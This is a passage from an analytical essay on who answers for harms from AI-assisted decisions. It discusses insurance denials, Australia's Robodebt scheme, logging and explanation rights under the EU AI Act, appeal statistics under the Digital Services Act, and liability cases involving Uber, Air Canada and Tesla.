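The dispute resembles the problem of many hands, since the company told the court that thousands of current and former employees were involved in notices ending coverage. The physicians might also be in a crumple zone if targets and referrals left them little real choice. But they had medical training and the authority to approve care, so establishing this would require evidence about their workloads and incentives. A true responsibility gap seems unlikely. If managers did tell staff to keep stays within 1% of a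 prediction, they could have foreseen that some patients would need longer, and they could have changed the target.

### Robodebt, where the checks were missing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had far fewer people in the process. It looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between tax and welfare records, for example by contacting employers. Robodebt largely removed that work and left recipients to prove they owed nothing.

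Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having earned that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when they had earned nothing, and would calculate a debt.

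Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. In its 2023 report, the public inquiry known as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Robodebt, because the system didn't learn and anyone who understood averaging could predict its errors. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that the method lacked a legal basis. The commission could therefore criticise particular ministers and senior officials, although this took years and a public inquiry. The company behind nH Predict says a physician made each denial, so it can point to a person who made the decision, which the Australian government couldn't do. A human signature can make it harder to see what part the software and the managers played.

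### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions meant to keep people responsible for what a system does. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires the system's conduct to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

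Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so an automatic payment rule could satisfy both. An adjuster who approves everything in 20 seconds might not satisfy either one. "System" here includes the software and the people and procedures around it.

Robodebt fails the tracking condition because what mattered was how much someone had earned in a given fortnight, and an annual average can't show that. The tracing condition is less of a problem, because some officials understood the method and its likely effects.

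For nH Predict, the most relevant reason is whether the patient still needs daily skilled care. The families claim that the software ignores individual needs, such as other diseases or an illness caught during the stay. Even if it does, the process as a whole could still meet the tracking condition if a coordinator or physician takes those needs into account, as the company says they do. But if staff had to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, the process responded to the prediction and, through it, to the company's interest in shorter stays.

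This exposes a weakness in the tracking condition. A process that cuts costs exactly as managers intend responds very well to human reasons, but not to the patient's. The condition works only if someone first settles which reasons are relevant, and much of the disagreement between the families and the company is about that.

Tracing is also uncertain. The physicians understood what a denial would mean for a patient but, by the company's account, didn't use the prediction. The software's developers understood the prediction but may have known little about how managers used it. A member of the AI Review Board might have understood both, and the documents the court has ordered may show whether anyone did.

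The tracking and tracing conditions have no set measurements or pass mark, but an insurer could test for them roughly. It could check tracking by taking 50 old claims, adding or removing a decisive document such as a plumber's report, and running them through the whole process, including the adjusters. If the final decisions rarely change, the process isn't responding to the evidence. It could check tracing by asking the head of claims to explain ten recent refusals and predict which kinds of claim the model will get wrong. A head of claims who can't do this is accountable in name but doesn't understand the system well enough to control it.

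## Records, appeals and liability after a harmful decision

A head of claims who has to explain ten refusals needs records of how each one came about. The customer needs the same records to appeal, and a court needs them to decide who should pay. If the insurer had no record that its agent stored the plumber's report as an invoice, an appeal would start from the same incomplete file that misled the adjuster.

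### What a record should contain

Suppose the burst-pipe customer complains three months after the refusal, and someone at the insurer has to reconstruct the decision.

| Record | What it would show about the burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|
| Every document received, and where the software stored it | The plumber's report arrived, and the agent misfiled it |
| The model version, instructions and thresholds in force that day | Whether a manager had recently changed them |
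| The recommendation and its time | The agent proposed a refusal before anyone opened the file |
| The documents the adjuster opened | The adjuster saw the photographs but not the report |
| The adjuster's name, limit and power to override | The adjuster could have paid the claim |
| The decision and the reason for it | The adjuster found nothing that contradicted the photographs |
| Who approved the agent for use, and what they tested | Nobody had tested how it files plumbers' reports |

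An ordinary approval log might hold only the adjuster's name, the time and the word "approved". It is accurate, but it names only someone who had little chance of preventing the mistake, so it can help create a moral crumple zone. The first and last rows of the table would lead the investigator to the misfiled report and to the people who could have tested for the fault.

### The AI Act's logging duties

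The EU's AI Act requires less than this. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Logs from an employer's tool for ranking job applicants need only make the tool's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. A regulator might read that requirement broadly, but an employer could argue that it complies by logging how the software ranked each applicant, without recording which recruiter rejected them.

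The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. *Article 19* puts a similar duty on providers. These duties are among the high-risk rules that the EU postponed to December 2027 or August 2028.

Six months is short compared with the time a dispute can take. In the nH Predict case, the court's order to hand over documents about the software came more than three years after the patient's injury. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have none left by the time a customer found a lawyer. But the GDPR doesn't let organisations hold personal data for longer than they need it, so they can't keep everything indefinitely. A sensible retention period would last at least until the customer can no longer complain or sue.

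### Why an approval log doesn't prove that review took place

Suppose the log shows that an adjuster approved the refusal at 14:15. The entry would be the same whether the adjuster read every document and agreed with the agent, read only the summary, or clicked without reading anything.

Response times can reveal the hastiest approvals, but a slow review isn't necessarily careful. Written reasons are better evidence if they refer to something the recommendation didn't mention, because an adjuster could repeat the agent's explanation without reading anything else.

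Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains why this is also a problem for regulators. The AI Act requires people to be capable of overriding a system, but regulators can't tell from the output whether they are. Regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned and trained a reviewer, which Bauer considers a poor proxy. He runs a compliance firm and his paper is mainly a mathematical model, but the knee-scan study supports him on this point, because warnings about the AI's mistakes didn't stop it from misleading clinicians.

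The value of an approval depends on how many errors the reviewer normally catches. Suppose 2% of the agent's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer never overturns a correct one. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, only 0.2% of the approved recommendations will be wrong. If the reviewer catches 10%, 1.8% will be wrong, which is hardly better than with no review. An insurer that wants its approvals to count as evidence should therefore keep the results of its planted-error tests along with the log, although those results can't establish what an adjuster did in a particular case.

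### The right to an explanation

A customer rarely sees any of these records. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people the right to an explanation from the deployer, which must describe the role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies if:

- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Annex III areas, other than critical infrastructure;
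- the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly;
- the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant after software ranked her 140th of 200. The employer couldn't refuse to explain merely because a person made the final choice. A useful explanation might be that the recruiter read only the 50 highest-ranked applications, and that the software ranked hers low because it found no safety certificate. The applicant could then point out that the certificate was on the second page.

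However, Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision, or even to a review of the existing one. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That is a good test, and "Our system assisted a trained recruiter" would fail it, because it describes the AI system's role but wouldn't help the applicant challenge the decision.

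The burst-pipe customer probably has no right under Article 86, since the only types of insurance Annex III covers are life and health. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the EU postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies already. But it protects people only against high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

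### Appeals against online platforms

Most available figures on appeals come from social media and online marketplaces, where software makes or supports many decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users two ways to challenge these decisions without going to court. They can complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint using software alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

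Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an unofficial tally of the largest platforms' own reports, puts the rate at 39.1% for the second half of 2025. The platforms reported only about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided, but 85.5% of the out-of-court decisions went against them.

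The way the bodies reach their decisions makes that last figure less damning than it looks. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a Dublin body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. The body asks the platform for the disputed post and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't supply the material within 30 days, the body can decide for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 72% of its decisions were defaults. When its staff could examine the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Counting the defaults as overturned decisions would raise that to 88%.

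Defaults probably explain much of Maynard's 85.5% too. He suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may judge themselves too leniently, but the rate could be high without either because most cases end without anyone looking at the post. The same caution applies to the 84.4% of concluded proceedings in which User Rights, a Berlin body, found the platform's decision unjustified. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that missing information determined 66% of User Rights' decisions in disputes over restricted content, where it expected the platform to supply the material. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software.

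In the six months from April to September 2026, the Appeals Centre received 43,000 disputes, compared with 24,000 in the previous twelve months, and overturned about 75% of the decisions it reviewed (Anews' *Social media platforms fail to remove reported scams, EU report finds* (2026)).

| Who reports it | Period | What the rate covers | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | First two years | 165 million internal appeals | 30% |
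| Maynard | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million internal complaints | 39.1% |
| Maynard | July–December 2025 | 7,770 out-of-court decisions | 85.5% |
| Eder and colleagues | 2025 | Concluded proceedings at User Rights | 84.4% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | About 2,900 decisions after seeing the content | 59% |
| Anews | April–September 2026 | Decisions the Appeals Centre reviewed | About 75% |

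### What the overturn rates can't show

These percentages combine decisions by software with decisions by people, and they cover only the decisions that somebody challenged, so none of them is the error rate of automated moderation. If users appeal 5% of a platform's removals and win 39% of those appeals, the platform has admitted to errors in about 2% of all removals. The figures don't show how many of the other 95% were mistakes.

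The mix of cases also affects the overturn rate. The Appeals Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave up reported content, 52% of decisions to remove content, and 35% of the few account suspensions it could examine. It began taking disputes about scams in December 2025, and by March 2026 scams were its largest category. In its first 45 decisions on reported scams that platforms had left online, it overturned the platform's decision 80% of the time. The rise from 59% to 75% may reflect a larger share of scam cases, so it doesn't establish that platforms became worse at moderation.

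Some selection effects favour the platforms. At User Rights, platforms conceded at the start of proceedings in 35.8% of completed cases. If a dispute-settlement body left those cases out of its overturn rate, a platform could lower the rate by quickly conceding the disputes it expected to lose.

Internal reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. In Maynard's tally, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users complained about, and the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. SHEIN may make far more mistakes or be far more willing to correct them. YouTube also suspended people about 1.5 million times for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which could discourage some users with good cases from complaining.

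### Rulings that don't bind

Platforms must engage with the out-of-court bodies in good faith, but they don't have to follow the rulings, and users can still go to court. Whether a ruling takes effect therefore depends on the platform. TikTok users who went to User Rights got what they asked for in 69% of cases, LinkedIn users in 53%, and users of Meta's platforms in less than 7%. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

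Slowness is another weakness. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, which may be acceptable for a photographer whose picture disappeared but not for someone about to send money to a fraudster.

On Bovens's definition, the dispute bodies are forums that can question a platform and judge its conduct, but they leave the consequences largely to others. Platforms do face some consequences. They have to publish how many rulings they implement, and the DSA lists implementing rulings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create, so a regulator could hold a poor record against them.

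Platforms also pay for the proceedings, whoever wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that the fees now reward the eleven certified bodies for the number of cases they handle rather than the quality of their decisions. The concern is reasonable, since users choose where to take a dispute and might prefer a body that usually rules in their favour. But the rate of defaults is high because platforms don't send the content to the bodies. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts.

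A default decision is in effect an arbitration rule for missing records, under which the user wins if the company can't or won't show what it based its decision on. If the rulings were binding, the rule would give companies a strong reason to keep good records. An insurer could adopt the rule voluntarily by paying any disputed claim for which it can't produce the documents the adjuster saw.

### Who answered in three cases

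Courts can impose consequences that the dispute bodies can't, but they don't always direct them at the same party.

The safety driver had been streaming a television programme when Uber's test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the driver a "liability sponge" whose liability excused the failures of the design. This goes a little too far, because Uber did settle. But no court had to decide how much of the fault lay with Uber, which had asked one person to watch a mostly reliable system for hours.

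*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned advice that a chatbot gave a customer without any employee involved. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had been negligent in giving him inaccurate information, and ordered it to pay about C$812, which the airline said it would do. The small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere, since a company is responsible for what it tells customers whether an employee or a program wrote the words.

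In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The company was to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

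McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims. Tesla blamed the crash on his distraction. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury concluded Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. The jury accepted both explanations in part, because McGee should have watched the road and Tesla should have expected that some drivers wouldn't.

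The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court based that limit on the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million.

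| Case | The person's role | Who answered, and how | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Employed to watch the road and intervene | The driver, through a criminal conviction; Uber, through a settlement | Closed |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | None before the answer reached the customer | The airline, for negligent misrepresentation | Decided; the airline said it would comply |
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, 2025 | Driving with assistance | Tesla, for 33% of the fault; the driver settled | Appeal pending in August 2026 |

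Three cases from different areas of law are not enough to establish a trend. A criminal court decides whether a particular person committed an offence, whereas a civil court can divide the cost of a harm among several parties. The cases do suggest that when a person works alongside the system, the company can argue that this person was responsible. Air Canada could make that argument only about the chatbot itself.

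### Statutes that settle liability in advance

Waiting for a court to divide the blame is slow, and lawmakers have started to settle parts of the question beforehand.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. Each must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The car can signal the user-in-charge to take over, but it must give them time to respond, and the immunity ends when that time runs out.

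This division is much clearer than the one the Uber driver had. She had to notice the system's failures herself, while a user-in-charge is answerable for the driving only after a request to take over and a fair chance to react. Compensation is handled separately under a 2018 law, which makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The authorisation scheme isn't fully in operation yet because it needs further regulations, and the government had been aiming for the second half of 2027.

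California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An airline in California couldn't use Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. But the law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault.

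The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for defective products. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Claimants can ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. Htin leaves out the second condition and describes the presumption as following from complexity alone.

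The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system. It wouldn't help the burst-pipe customer, because the floor was already ruined and the customer lost only the €6,000 payment. The directive applies mainly to manufacturers. If a hospital buys a sound product but gives its doctors no time to check the output, a patient harmed as a result would normally have to rely on national negligence law.

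A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made such claims easier to prove. Bauer notes that the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and has no replacement planned. The rules on harm caused by careless use of an AI system, rather than by a defect, therefore still differ between EU countries.

### How liability changes who prevails

Liability also affects decisions before any harm occurs, because reviewers can guess how a court would judge them. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit by a patient against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

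About 73% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when the AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the flag. The figure was 56% when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. For lung cancer, the corresponding figures were about 79%, 65% and 64%. The radiologist had made the same mistake each time, so the increase came from the recorded disagreement with the AI.

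This gives radiologists a reason to accept a flag they believe is wrong. If they dismiss it and a cancer appears later, the flag becomes evidence against them, whereas a healthy woman called back for an unnecessary appointment is unlikely to sue. Even if a hospital's written policy gives the radiologist the final say, fear of liability may push its radiologists towards the "either" rule, under which any flag leads to a recall.

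Jurors also see a very unrepresentative sample of decisions. The arbiters in the London screening study were right in about 96% of the cases where they overruled the AI. Only the other 4% could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer, and each jury would hear only one of those cases.

Information about the AI's reliability can partly correct this. In the *NEJM AI* experiment, participants who learned how often the system's flags were false alarms were less inclined to side with the patient, though the effect was much clearer for the brain bleed than for the cancer. A hospital should therefore record the system's false-alarm rate as carefully as its individual flags. The participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate or hear opposing experts, so real juries might react less strongly.

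Removing reviewers' liability would create the opposite problem. RAND cites research in which people were less prone to automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability of this kind covers both missed errors and needless overrides, whereas a lawsuit usually follows only one of them. Employers can judge reviewers on a sample of all their decisions and defend reviewers who overruled the system for good reasons.

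### A negligence standard based on capacity to oversee

Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, wants negligence law to consider whether the person in the loop could actually have caught the error. He starts from a test that American courts often use, the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

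*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a serious fracture on one scan in 1,000, and each miss causes €20,000 of harm. The expected harm is €20 per scan. If a second look by a doctor costs €5 and catches 60% of the misses, it prevents €12 of harm per scan, so leaving it out would be negligent. But if the fractures are almost invisible to people and the doctor catches only 10%, the hospital spends €5 to prevent €2 of harm, and the second look mainly provides someone to blame.

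Htin describes the burden in such cases as approaching infinity, because the clinician would have to see what human eyes can't. It seems more accurate to put the problem on the other side of the formula, where the benefit of the check approaches zero. The practical conclusion is the same, that the law should look for the precaution elsewhere. He proposes three duties:

- The deployer must design the reviewer's role around what people can do. For example, reviewers might record their own judgement before seeing the system's, see how uncertain the system is and which data influenced it, and train on cases where it fails.
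- The developer must show that its system is robust and that people can oversee it. If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, the court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.
- Both must monitor the system after release and report failures, and the developer must fix known faults.

The proposal would help someone like the Uber driver, because a court would have to examine what the company did to keep her attentive. Htin prefers it to strict liability, under which developers would pay for defects regardless of fault, because he thinks strict liability would burden innovation and open-source development with risks nobody could foresee. He also points out that negligence law can adapt as new failures become known.

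But much of the proposal would let companies prove their care with documents, so it is open to Bauer's criticism of oversight rules, that procedure is a poor proxy for capability. Some of the recommended measures have failed in experiments. Doctors who recorded their own judgement first did no better in the heart-sound study, and image-based explanations didn't protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. A hospital could adopt both measures, keep complete records and receive the benefit of the doubt in court, yet still have reviewers who miss most errors. Checking against NIST's and ISO's standards wouldn't reveal this, because neither sets a minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch.

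A court could answer the objection by asking for results as well as procedures. The hospital would have to show how many planted errors its doctors caught under normal working conditions. The doctor's own liability would depend on whether a competent colleague with the same time and information would have caught the harmful error. Small clinics might struggle to afford these tests, so developers or professional bodies would probably have to run some of them.

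Bauer proposes contracts in which a provider that claims to have capable people behind its AI system promises a payment if the work fails. This promise would be expensive for a provider whose reviewers were only a formality. The payment has to exceed the loss, because clients can't always prove that a failure occurred. If a client would lose €20,000 and could prove the failure half the time, the payment would have to be €40,000 for the client to break even on average. Better logs would reduce that amount by making failures easier to prove.

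Such a promise is worth only as much as the provider can pay, and a court might refuse to enforce it as a penalty. English courts can uphold a payment larger than the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human oversight as such an interest. The arrangement protects the client who signed the contract, but a patient or insurance customer affected by the decision would usually have no claim under it.
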